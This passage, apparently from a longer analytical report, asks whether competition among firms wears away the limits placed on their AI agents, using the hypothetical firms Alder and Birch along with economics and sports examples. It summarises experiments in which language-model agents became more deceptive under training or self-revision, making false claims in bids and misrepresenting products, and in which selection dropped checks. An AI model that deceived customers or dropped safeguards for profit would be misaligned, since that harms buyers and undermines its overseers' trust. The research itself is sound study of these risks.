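Even a rival that obtained every file would get only part of Birch's advantage. Suppose Birch's agent saves $10,000 a year more than the average agent, and firms that copy it exactly save $4,000 more than the average. The other $6,000 came from things that stayed at Birch, such as its order volume, its records of past quotes and an employee who knows which suppliers are short of work. Animal breeders similarly predict the offspring's advantage by multiplying the chosen parents' advantage by its heritability, which in this example is 0.4. An exact copy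 of an agent can therefore be much less successful than the original, and heredity in AI markets could be anywhere from weak to almost complete.

### Twenty agents in two markets

Pilgrim and colleagues built copying into their experiment, so it shows what happens if people copy successful agents but not whether people would copy them. Their twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong.

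In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer and could write as much as they liked. In the other, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid 1 unit for each token of output (a token is a short word or a piece of one). To break even, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second. At the start, the agents were right 37 percent of the time and wrote about 310 tokens, so in either market the average agent lost more than 200 units a round and could expect to go bankrupt in about five rounds.

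A third condition had no money. Each round the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of other randomly chosen agents. This neutral condition shows how much prompts change through rewording alone. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Original 20 prompts with surviving descendants |
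|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The rise from 38 to 67 percent in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but Claude, which also did the rewording, may tend to make prompts more thorough, which would raise accuracy without any selection. If so, about half of the improvement in the market with fines came from the rewording. The final accuracy of 94 percent in that market was still significantly higher than the neutral 67 percent (p = 0.04). The fall to 10 percent is stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy moved in the opposite direction from the neutral condition.

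Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2024, in which Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a game of repeated donations. The top half of the players survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those running on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no neutral condition, so nobody can tell how much of this came from selection and how much from how each model tends to turn advice into a strategy.

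### Why accuracy collapsed when only tokens had a price

In the market that charged for tokens, an accurate agent earned as much as an inaccurate one that wrote the same amount. Accuracy still fell, because selection for agents that used fewer tokens also favored less accurate ones. A language model gets more sums right when it writes out its intermediate steps, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents that answered at least one question, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was about as high in the neutral condition, so the correlation is a property of the model.

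Purchasing agents could stop following their approved supplier list in the same way, even if ignoring it didn't make hinges cheaper. Checking each supplier uses computing time, so firms that copied the agents with the lowest computing bills would tend to copy agents that skip the check. Firms that copied the agents with the fewest rejected deliveries might instead copy agents that do the check.

The surviving prompts in the token market contained lines such as "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". These limits on effort spread because effort cost more than it earned. Where errors brought fines, the successful prompts included instructions to work step by step and check calculations. Both results fit the rule that competition threatens a limit only where the limit costs more than it saves. But an agent that stays silent when accuracy pays nothing gives up no profit, so it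 isn't bounded in the sense that matters for the selection argument.

In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, so even parts of that founder's prompt that didn't help it succeed could have spread. If the prompt had contained a harmless spending cap, nearly every agent in the market could have inherited it, unless Claude dropped it when rewording the prompt. Claude's instructions explicitly allowed it to add or remove constraints.

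Pilgrim and colleagues present their work as a demonstration under minimal conditions. They used one model and one kind of task, and their agents did not trade, communicate or set prices. An agent's income did not depend on how well the others did, so any agent that covered its costs could survive forever, as in Alchian's version of the selection argument.

### Training and self-revision

Firms can improve their agents without waiting for bankruptcies, by training them on what has sold well. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 1,024 electronics products, the model wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers with different personalities, and the researchers trained the model on the pitches that most of the customers preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.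 The researchers did the same for election messages and social media posts.

The trained Llama won about 56 percent of its sales contests against the untrained version. Human readers also preferred its descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 percent to 2.4 or 2.6 percent, depending on the method. Qwen's pitches sold hardly any better after training, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9 percent to 1.3 or 1.4 percent. This makes it hard to argue that the added deception was a trade-off for higher sales.

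Results on the other tasks were also mixed. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 percent to as much as 4.8 percent, while Llama's fell from 7.8 percent to as low as 5.5 percent, although both models became more popular. Harmful behaviour rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original, usually from a low base. The abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was, because it pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales from one training method with a 14 percent rise in misrepresentation from the other.

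This experiment involved training rather than selection, since no agent went bankrupt or inherited anything from another. It still shows how a firm could lose a limit without deleting it. El and Zou report that harmful behaviour increased even when they told the models to stay truthful. Alder could likewise leave a rule in its agent's prompt but weaken the rule's effect by training the agent on its most profitable deals.

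An agent can also revise its own instructions. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents running on six models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities and costs, while the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders claimed. After one session, the agent reviewed it and rewrote its instructions once. Among agents without explicit permission to deceive, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns that contained a false claim rose from 64 to 78 percent. The other five models also won more often and made more false claims.

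However, most of the lying came before the revision. GPT-5 had already made at least one false claim in 94 percent of its sessions, so it mainly learned to bid better. Ying and colleagues also ran a version that steered the revision towards honesty, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract. But by their own measures, it still made false claims in about 40 percent of its turns, and more per session than agents that revised their instructions freely. Since the agent steered towards honesty wasn't honest, the experiment can't show whether honest agents lose.

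Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once almost everyone uses it, no rare alternative can do better. Testing that would require introducing a few agents that behave differently into a population of deceivers, but their experiment had no population and only one round in which agents rewrote their own instructions. It also had no reputations, so clients could not avoid a bidder who had lied to them before. Self-revision could still contribute to selection in a real market, because other firms can copy an agent's rewritten instructions.

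### When a rigid rule wipes out every copy

Identical agents make the same mistake at the same time, a danger of exact copying that none of these experiments tested. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies this danger with a mathematical model of selection. All copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In some periods the environment rewards completing the task, and in others it rewards obeying the rule. Copies that made the rewarded choice multiply by *m*, and the others disappear.

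Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of periods. A population whose copies all choose the task dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a share *f* of the copies chooses the task, and the environment rewards the task with probability *p*, the long-run growth rate is

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

The population grows fastest when *f* equals *p*, with 80 percent of its copies choosing the task and 20 percent choosing the rule. A copy in that population succeeds 68 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for one that always chooses the task. The argument is Kelly's, with copies of an agent in place of money. It depends on all the copies facing the same customer. If each copy faced its own customer, a population that always chose the task would grow fastest.

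The model also covers agents with an absolute prohibition. If the environment never rewards the forbidden action, the prohibition doesn't affect survival and the population keeps it. If the environment rewards that action 5 percent of the time, a population that never takes it survives for 20 decisions on average. This doesn't show that a firm would fail if its agent refused profitable deals, because the model removes every copy that misses a reward, while Alder doesn't go bankrupt when it turns down one cheap shipment.

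Brennan and colleagues show that the result changes if refusing agents keep some of their copies. For example, if a refusal eliminates 90 percent of the population's copies, then under the growth formula, always refusing gives the fastest growth as long as the environment rewards the forbidden action in no more than 10 percent of periods. The smaller the penalty for a missed opportunity, the more often an agent can miss one and still be of the fastest-growing type.

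They also trained small neural networks, without selection, first in an environment that rewarded good conduct and then in one that rewarded only finished tasks. Networks that kept training on their whole history broke the rules 12 percent of the time after about 21 exposures to each situation in the new environment, while those that trained only on their latest experience broke them more than 97 percent of the time after three or four. The networks were far simpler than language models, so the results are only weak evidence about commercial agents, but they suggest that how long a learned limit lasts may depend on what a developer keeps in the training data.

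### The test that is missing

None of these experiments has a limited agent compete for market share against an otherwise identical agent without the limit. The simulated market in *Agent Bazaar* comes closest, because some of its firms were instructed never to sell below cost, even if their rivals did. When Gemini 3 Flash ran all five firms and customers compared three prices, more than 80 percent of the firms failed even when three of the five had this instruction, compared with 7 percent when all five had it.

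The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to run the firms with the rule. These competed against firms without the rule, run by untrained copies of the same model. By the end, between 84 and 99 percent of the firms with the rule survived, compared with 68 percent of the others. This doesn't show that the rule caused the difference, because only the firms with the rule were run by the trained model. The firms without the rule benefited too, since none of them had survived before the training. If a limit also helps a firm's competitors survive, firms with the limit may last without becoming more common relative to them. Firms in the simulation also didn't copy successful ones, and the results give survival rates for each type, not shares of sales.

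Other simulations compare different models. In *Market-Bench* (2026), competing firms go bankrupt when their funds fall below zero. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), eight language models competed for work against two fixed policies, and the top two models took about 15 percent of the market each. GPT-OSS-120B took the lead by underbidding aggressively. Models differ in many ways at once, so such results can't isolate the effect of a limit. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes economic simulations with language models as small and heavily restricted, often to two agents and a fixed way of interacting.

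A better test could start with 20 simulated cabinet makers that all use the same model and prompt, except that ten of the prompts include Alder's instruction to accept any hinge at $1.00 or less. The firms would sell to the same customers and expand out of retained earnings, so that one firm's growth could lower the price for the rest. The main result would be each type's share of sales. In some runs, hinges would cost so little that the limit never mattered, and in others, long searches would cost more than they saved. If the firms with the $1.00 limit lost share in those runs too, the cause would be something other than forgone savings.

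The test would need to run for much longer than 25 rounds. If the capped firms grew 1 percent more slowly per round, their share would fall only from 50 to 44 percent in 25 rounds, a change that random variation could easily hide. After 200 rounds it would be about 12 percent. The researchers should also start some runs with a single capped firm among uncapped ones, and others with a single uncapped firm among capped ones, because which type does better may depend on which is more common.

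The experiments should vary copying separately. In one set of runs, no firm could change its agent, so only growth and bankruptcy would affect the outcome. In another, each failed firm would take over a successful firm's prompt, as in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, with a neutral version to measure the effect of rewording. In a third, human managers would see their rivals' profits and prompts and decide which lines to copy. If they copied Birch's bargaining instructions but kept their own spending caps, the caps could survive in a market where capped firms would otherwise die out.

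## How fast and how noisy selection is, among firms and among users of AI

A growth gap of 1 percent a year takes decades to change a market much, and few markets stay the same for that long. Whether selection matters in practice depends on the size of the growth gap and on how much luck affects each firm's results.

### How long it takes to displace a type of firm

Suppose firms with agents like Birch's grow faster than firms with agents like Alder's by *g* a year, with growth compounding continuously. The odds are the market share of Alder's type divided by the share of Birch's. After *t* years they equal

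starting odds × exp(−*gt*).

If the two types start with equal market shares, the odds start at 1, and Alder's type is down to 1 percent of the market when they reach 1 to 99. That takes ln 99 / *g*, or about 4.6/*g*, years, which is 230 years for a gap of 2 percent a year, 23 years for 20 percent and less than five years for 100 percent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the gap between firms with limited AI agents and firms with unlimited ones. If the better type starts with only 1 percent of the market, it needs another 4.6/*g* years to reach half.

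Alder's hinges produce a much smaller gap than any of these. Its limit costs 40 cents on a cabinet that costs $200 to make. If both firms turn their capital over once a year and reinvest all their profit, Birch grows about 0.2 percent a year faster, and firms like Alder take about 2,300 years to fall to 1 percent of the market. Debt shortens this time. If both firms borrow nine-tenths of their capital, the owner puts up only $20 per cabinet, so the same 40 cents makes a gap of 2 percent a year and the decline takes about 230 years.

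Customers could speed up selection far more. Birch could cut its price by 40 cents, and if builders always bought from the cheapest maker, Alder would lose its orders within months. So the speed of selection depends heavily on how readily customers move to more efficient firms. Economists call this movement reallocation.

### How luck hides the gap

A firm's growth also varies for reasons that have nothing to do with its agent, such as a fire or the loss of a large customer. Suppose the difference between Birch's growth and Alder's averages *g* a year but varies around that average with a standard deviation of *s*, independently from year to year. After *T* years Birch's expected lead is *gT*, while the standard deviation of the lead is only *s*√*T*, because good and bad years partly cancel. The expected lead is twice the standard deviation when

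*T* = (2*s*/*g*)².

With a gap of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 30 percent, that takes 144 years. After ten years, the firm with the worse agent is ahead in about 30 percent of such pairs.

The next table compares the two formulas, again as an illustration, with *s* at 30 percent.

| Growth gap per year | Years to fall from half the market to 1% | Years until the lead is twice its standard deviation |
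|---|---|---|
| 2% | 230 | 900 |
| 5% | 92 | 144 |
| 20% | 23 | 9 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 0.4 |

Halving the gap doubles the first number but quadruples the second, so luck matters most when the gap is small.

The second column of years applies to one pair of firms. If a hundred firms run agents like Alder's and a hundred run agents like Birch's, most of the luck averages out. The standard deviation of the difference between the two groups' averages is then 3 percent instead of 30, and a gap of 5 percent can be distinguished from luck after about a year and a half. An economist with data on all 200 firms could tell which agent was better long before any one owner could. But luck that affects a whole group at once doesn't average out. If every firm with a capped agent uses the same model and the model's vendor has an outage, data from a hundred firms is little more informative than data from one.

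### How much inefficiency industries tolerate

Real industries contain much larger differences than 40 cents in $200. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Chad Syverson reported that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. A spread this wide is unlikely if selection quickly removes inefficient firms, unless new ones appear just as quickly or much of the spread is measurement error.

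Management varies widely too. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and scored each firm's management. Firms with better scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, as the selection argument predicts. But many badly managed firms were still in business, and they were more common where competition was weak or where a family had handed control to the eldest son. The study compares firms that differ in many ways, so it can't show how quickly bad management would harm a given firm.

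One reason inefficient firms last is that markets select for profit, and efficiency is only part of profit. Suppose two plants use the same inputs. One makes 120 cabinets and sells them at $190, and the other makes 100 and sells them at $230 because builders prefer its designs. Their revenues are $22,800 and $23,000, so they look almost equally productive if output is measured in dollars. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries in which they could observe quantities and prices separately. Plants that made more from the same inputs tended to charge lower prices. Studies that measured productivity by revenue had therefore mixed up two opposing influences on survival, efficiency and demand, and understated both. For Alder, this means that efficiency matters more for survival than the older studies suggested, but also that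 a firm whose customers like its products can survive with a mediocre purchasing agent.

### Do concrete plants improve or close?

Plants in more competitive markets are more productive on average. Competition could cause this by closing the worst plants (selection) or by making plants improve (adaptation). In *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, Backus (2020) separated the two effects in the American ready-mix concrete industry.

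Concrete starts to harden in the truck, so plants compete only with others nearby, and the country contains hundreds of separate markets for nearly the same product. Backus used census data on these plants from 1982, 1987 and 1992, about 7,400 observations. He measured output in cubic yards, which avoids the problem with revenue. He measured competition mainly by the number of plants per square mile. An efficient plant may scare off rivals, so he relied on differences in plant numbers caused by local demand, such as building permits and spending on roads.

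The industry looks like a good place to find selection. About a third of the plants disappear between one census and the next, or nearly 8 percent a year. Productivity also varies widely. If it follows a bell curve, a plant at the 90th percentile produces twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th, a ratio close to Syverson's average for manufacturing.

Backus looked for selection in three ways. One was to check whether efficient plants had a larger share of output in crowded markets, as they would if customers there switched to them more readily. He found no significant sign of a larger share.

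He then used each plant's earlier productivity to allow for the fact that only plants good enough to stay open appear in the next census. He estimates that doubling the number of plants per square mile raises output by about 3.2 percent through improvement within plants and by about a tenth as much, 0.3 percent, through selection. (His coefficients, 4.56 and 0.46 percent, are for a one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of plants per square mile, which is more than a doubling.) The selection effect is not statistically different from zero, but given the uncertainty it could be about a quarter as large as the improvement.

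The third test compared plants across the whole range of productivity, and the most productive gained as much from competition as the least productive. If competition worked by closing the worst plants, it would raise the bottom of the range and leave the top unchanged. Since the best plants are the least likely to close, at least some of them must have been doing something differently. Backus found some evidence that plants in crowded markets specialize more and use more management.

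Earlier studies found that unproductive concrete plants close more often, and he does not conclude that selection is absent. He finds that tougher competition doesn't make closures noticeably more selective. His main estimate also assumes that plants do nothing to influence how their underlying productivity develops, which is a strong assumption given his finding that plants in this industry respond to competition.

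Selection also faces an obstacle in Backus's data because productive plants tend to lose their advantage. The correlation between a plant's productivity in one year and the next is 0.77, so a plant that is 10 percent better than average this year will, on average, be 7.7 percent better next year and 2.7 percent better after five years. Suppose its advantage makes it grow 5 percent faster than a rival this year, and the growth gap fades at the same rate. Its total gain on the rival over all future years is about 24 percent. If the two started level, the better plant would end up with 55 percent of their combined business, not 99 percent. Part of the apparent fading may be measurement error, and an AI agent's instructions could stay the same for longer than a plant's productivity advantage lasts. But the formula for speed assumes that the gap never closes, and gaps between plants in this industry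 close quickly.

For Alder, concrete suggests that competition would usually show up as an edited prompt and only occasionally as a closed factory.

### How long football coaches took to correct a mistake

Adaptation can also be slow, even when the stakes are high and everyone can see what everyone else does. Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, tested Alchian and Friedman's selection argument on professional American football because conditions there seemed favourable to selection. Teams gain by winning, and they face the same decisions in public in every game. Head coaches earned about $3 million a year on average, and more than 20 percent of them lost or left their jobs each year.

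A football team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards, and if it succeeds it gets four more. On fourth down it can "go for it", which means trying to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent gets the ball at that spot. It can also try to kick a field goal, worth three points, or punt, which gives the opponent the ball but usually farther back.

Romer used play-by-play records of 732 games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how many points having the ball is worth at each place on the field. He looked only at first quarters, when teams have little reason to worry about the clock. These values let him compare kicking on fourth down with going for it from any position. Teams seldom went for it, so he estimated their chances of success from third-down plays, then checked that actual fourth-down attempts had turned out about the same.

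Romer judged that going for it was better on average in 1,068 cases, and teams kicked in 959 of them. In the 1,604 cases where kicking was better, they went for it only nine times. One of the clearest mistakes was kicking from two yards out. A field goal there is almost certain, while an attempt at a touchdown, worth seven points with the extra kick, succeeds about three times in seven. Both choices are therefore worth about three points immediately, but a failed touchdown attempt leaves the opponent with the ball near its own goal line. Romer calculated that a team at the two-yard line should try for the touchdown if its chance of success was better than 18 percent, yet teams kicked in all nine such cases in his data.

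He estimated that better choices over a whole game would raise a team's chance of winning by about 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. The formula for luck shows why owners could not have discovered this from results. The result of one game between even teams has a standard deviation of half a win, so an advantage of 0.021 wins a game equals two standard deviations of the average result only after (2 × 0.5 / 0.021)², or about 2,270, games, which is more than 140 seasons of 16 games. If a coach lasts five seasons, a bold one wins fewer than two extra games and has a better record than an equally good cautious coach only about 60 percent of the time, so firing losing coaches could hardly remove the mistake.

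Teams could instead have learned from analysis, which had existed for decades. *Footballonomics* (2016) notes that researchers had reported similar errors since 1967. A journal published Romer's paper in 2006. Michael Lewis, writing for ESPN that year about football's resistance to the paper, said it had been on the internet for more than four years. Yam and Lopez, in *What was lost?* (2019), knew of no evidence that coaches had changed their decisions in response.

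The number of attempts followed the same pattern. Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* reports that teams went for it 463 times in 1994, 456 times in 2004 and 451 times in 2014. In 2024 they went for it 766 times, 60 percent more per game than in 2014. The change was quick once it began. ProFootballTalk's *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020) reported that with one yard to go, teams went for it less than half the time in 2017 and 69 percent of the time early in the 2020 season. So the correction started about 15 years after Romer's paper first circulated and about 50 years after the first warnings.

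Some of this caution may not have been a mistake. Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, points out that the records round the distance a team needs, while a coach can see whether "one yard" is really an inch. If coaches went for it when the distance was shortest, their success rate overstates what the more cautious teams would have achieved. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) still describes a near-universal consensus that teams had been too conservative, though perhaps by less than the early studies claimed. Attempts succeeded 57 percent of the time in 2024, up from 46 percent in 2014, so teams may be going for it more often partly because their odds have improved.

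Football is unusual because its teams don't go bankrupt, so we can't use it to measure how fast firms disappear. But it does show that a small, steady loss can persist for a long time under strong competition if nobody can see it in the final results, and that a published calculation may not be enough to make people act.

### Faster growth and a faster-changing environment

Companies that sell AI can grow much faster than cabinet makers, so they can also differ more in their growth rates. Suppose one developer triples its revenue every year while another doubles it. The growth gap is ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41, so the slower developer falls from half of their combined revenue to 1 percent in about 11 years. By then the slower developer would be more than 2,000 times its original size. No market is large enough for that, so growth at these rates would have to end before selection had finished.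 After that, a developer could gain share only by taking customers from the other.

The leading product also changes quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of the top model between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Even if the firm with the top model outgrew its rival by 100 percent a year, its share of their combined business would rise only from half to a little over 53 percent in seven weeks, before another model replaced it at the top.

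Only a handful of companies build models at that level, so most of those changes must have replaced a company's own model or returned the lead to a company that had held it before. They did not remove 17 developers. A developer that falls behind can catch up with its next release, so a lead in AI fades as a concrete plant's advantage does, but faster.

Rapid turnover of models doesn't necessarily protect a limit, because a firm can carry the same limit from each model to the next. If Alder's approved supplier list slows its growth by 1 percent a year whichever model it uses, the losses add up across all 17 changes. If the list instead slows growth by 3 percent a year with one model and raises it by 2 percent with the next, because the next model is easier to deceive, selection depends on the average effect. With equal time on each model, that is a loss of half a percent a year, and firms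 with the list would take about 900 years to fall from half the market to 1 percent. A limit is therefore most exposed to selection if it slows growth by about the same amount with every model.

### What firms can see of an agent's profits

Companies have trouble telling what AI earns them. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. These are firms' own reports, and an agent can raise profit even if no one can isolate its contribution. But a company that can't tell whether AI has affected its profit at all is unlikely to know how much profit a single spending cap has cost it.

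By the formula for luck, how long a firm needs to detect the effect of a limit on its AI agent depends on what the firm measures. Alder's limit costs it $20,000 a year. If its annual profit varies by $200,000 for other reasons, Alder would need about 400 years of accounts to see the effect. It could also run two agents side by side, one with the limit and one without, and compare their invoices. If the difference in price averages four cents a hinge and varies by ten cents from one purchase to the next, Alder could detect it after 25 purchases, perhaps within a week.

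Selection can act on losses that nobody has noticed, but the losses that are hardest to notice are usually small compared with the firm's other ups and downs. They make the firm grow only slightly slower than its rivals, so selection takes centuries to act on them. If a loss is large enough to ruin a firm in a few years, the owner can usually see it and fix it first. So a limit that causes a small, hard-to-notice loss may last a long time under competition among firms or among users of AI.

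Competition between deployers is therefore likely to work slowly, unless customers quickly switch to the cheapest seller or an agent's performance decides most of a firm's revenue. Competition between developers could work faster because their growth rates can differ by more, but the lead has changed too often for a single advantage to put one developer far ahead. If the best agent earned much larger rewards than its close rivals, growth rates could differ by more among both deployers and developers, though luck might then decide more of the outcomes.

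An AI agent's configuration can change much faster than a firm can. Suppose half the firms in a market have capped agents, 5 percent of those firms remove the cap each month, and no firm adds one. After a little over six years, only 1 percent of firms still have a capped agent, even if no firm has grown or shrunk. This depends on firms checking what the cap costs them and acting on what they find. Football coaches failed for decades to do the same with their own decisions.

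Fast selection of this kind also favours practices whose benefits show up quickly. Suppose Alder's $20,000 a year is entirely the cost of buying only from approved suppliers, and that without this rule the firm would have a 10 percent chance each year of losing $300,000 to fraud. The rule prevents an average loss of $30,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so it is worth keeping. But a firm that drops it starts saving money with the next invoice, and 73 percent of such firms will get through three years without a fraud. Any competitor that looked at their accounts during that time would see only the savings.

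## Whether steep rewards for being best sharpen selection or blur it

Suppose Alder and Birch also compete to furnish hotels, and each uses an AI agent to design its bids. Alder's agent must stop after ten drafts, which makes its designs 2 percent worse than Birch's. Each firm's revenue is proportional to the quality of its designs raised to the power *k*, so a higher *k* means steeper rewards. Birch's share of the market is then

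1 / (1 + 0.98ᵏ).

Birch gets 50.5 percent at *k* = 1, where Alder's limit hardly matters, and 73 percent at *k* = 50. Steep rewards therefore seem to turn even a slight limit into a large disadvantage.

But the quality of a design also depends on luck. Suppose each firm's quality varies independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 5 percent. The difference between the two firms then has a standard deviation of about 7 percent, so an average advantage of 2 percent puts Birch ahead in only about 61 percent of years. This figure is the same for every *k*, because steeper rewards only increase what the firm with the better design earns.

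| *k* | Birch's share without luck | Birch's average share with luck | Years in which Birch takes over 90% | Years in which Alder takes over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 50.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 55% | 54% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 73% | 60% | 37% | 18% |
| 200 | 98% | 61% | 55% | 33% |

Birch's average share rises as rewards get steeper (higher *k*), but it can never exceed 61 percent, because Birch has the better design only 61 percent of the time, even if the better design takes the whole market. The swings grow along with Birch's advantage. By the formula for luck, Birch's accumulated lead is twice its standard deviation after about 49 years at *k* = 1 and about 57 years at *k* = 50, so steep rewards don't help an owner tell sooner which agent is better.

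The swings matter more if one bad year can ruin a firm, because steep rewards then make selection faster but less accurate. Suppose a firm closes after any year in which it gets less than a tenth of the market. At *k* = 1 that practically never happens, so Birch's small advantage has decades to add up. At *k* = 50 the chance that one of the two firms closes in any given year is more than half, and a third of those closures are Birch's.

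### When the first winner reinvests

So far, each year has started afresh. Suppose instead that hotel contracts come up one at a time and each winner spends the proceeds on better design work, which moves the quality gap 10 percentage points in its favour. Alder has a 39 percent chance of winning the first contract. If it does, it goes from 2 points behind to 8 points ahead, and Birch has a 13 percent chance of winning the next. Alder ends up permanently ahead in about 37 percent of such markets.

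If each win moves the gap by only one point, Birch usually has time to recover from early bad luck, and Alder ends up ahead in about 17 percent of markets. Steeper rewards give the winner more to reinvest, so early luck is more likely to last.

Economists call this lock-in. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can commit an economy to one that is not necessarily the most efficient. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the model. Customers arrive in random order, and half naturally prefer technology A while half prefer B, but both technologies become more useful as they gain users.

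Suppose people who prefer technology B switch to A once A has 10 more users than B, and people who prefer A switch to B once B has 20 more users than A. Until one technology reaches its threshold, each new customer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. After that, everyone chooses the leader. A wins with probability 20/(10 + 20), or two thirds. An economist who knows everyone's preferences can calculate this probability but can't predict which technology will win.

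The opposite happens if a technology becomes less attractive as it spreads, for example because it uses up a scarce material. Customers then switch to whichever technology is behind, and early luck has no lasting effect on market shares.

Arthur's examples include the car engine. Petrol cars seem to have gained their decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two models were temporarily better than the steam cars of the time. Arthur thought steam might have been the better choice with equal development, though he advised caution about such engineering claims.

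Lock-in can preserve limits on agents as well as remove them. If most firms have built their purchasing systems around a capped agent, they may never adopt an uncapped one that is slightly better. But if the market is already locked in to uncapped agents, a small subsidy for capped ones won't bring them back. Arthur's model implies that small taxes and subsidies have no effect once one technology is far enough ahead.

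### How much feedback is too much

Lock-in requires feedback above a threshold that mathematicians have calculated. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, study a market in which customers arrive one at a time. The chance that the next customer chooses a given firm is proportional to α*n*ᵝ, where α is the firm's attractiveness, *n* is the number of customers it already has, and β is the strength of the feedback. Suppose Birch's α is 1, Alder's is 0.98, and each firm starts with one customer.

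If β is below 1, market shares eventually settle at fixed values, whatever happened early on. Stronger feedback helps the better firm in this range. Birch ends up with 51 percent of the market at β = 0.5, 55 percent at β = 0.9 and 73 percent at β = 0.98.

At β = 1, Birch's share is certain to approach 100 percent, but extremely slowly. Alder's share would fall to 1 percent only after about 10¹⁰⁰ customers. After a million customers, Birch is ahead in only about 57 percent of markets, so early luck still largely decides who leads.

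If β is above 1, one firm eventually gets every new customer, and it can be either firm. At β = 2, Birch wins only about 51 percent of the time. Feedback therefore makes selection more accurate up to a point, then less accurate as it gets stronger.

Steep rewards blur selection most in a new market. If both firms start with 10,000 customers and β is still 2, early luck matters much less and Birch wins more than 99 percent of the time. But in a market that large, a small head start can outweigh Birch's advantage. Alder almost certainly wins if it starts with clearly more than 50.5 percent of the customers. If a firm's appeal grows exponentially with its size, the result in a large market depends only on the head start, not on any difference in α.

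Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, studied how quickly one of two equally attractive firms comes to dominate. If β is above 1 and the market is already large, a firm with 52 percent of the customers will very probably never fall to 51 percent. But a clear leader can take a long time to emerge. At β = 1.5, the chance that the losing firm still has, say, 40 percent of the market falls only tenfold when the number of customers grows a hundredfold.

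When a leader's next dollar earns more than its last one did, the concavity condition of Blume and Easley's theorem fails, so the theorem can no longer be used to predict which firm survives. Returns in AI markets may not increase this way. The top AI model changes often, which suggests that a lead in quality has not yet given any developer a lasting hold on the market for models, though customers may still find it hard to leave a familiar vendor.

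### When a few firms can move the price

When there are only a few sellers, a firm can also win by being spiteful in Schaffer's sense, hurting its rival more than itself. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, have no production costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its own output alone. If Birch makes 6 units and Alder stays at 4, the price falls to 2, and Birch earns 12 while Alder earns 8.

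A firm that makes 6 units also can't be beaten at this game. If its rival makes a smaller amount *q*, the rival earns (6 − *q*)² less than the firm does. If both firms learn this and make 6, the price falls to the cost of production, which is zero. This is the textbook outcome of perfect competition, although neither firm has maximized its profit.

Schaffer's result does little to help limited agents, because the spiteful firm wins by producing more than a maximizer would. Suppose Alder's agent may make at most 3 units and Birch still makes 4. The price rises to 5, so Alder earns 15 and Birch earns 20. The limit lowers Alder's profit by 1 and raises Birch's by 4.

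Birch does even better if Alder reacts to its plans. Suppose Birch's owner tells its agent to treat each unit sold as worth 3 more than its price, and Alder knows this. Alder's best response is to cut its output to 3. Birch makes 6, the price is 3, and Birch earns 18 while Alder earns 9. Birch's agent is not trying to maximize profit, yet it earns more than the 16 a profit-maximizing agent would have earned.

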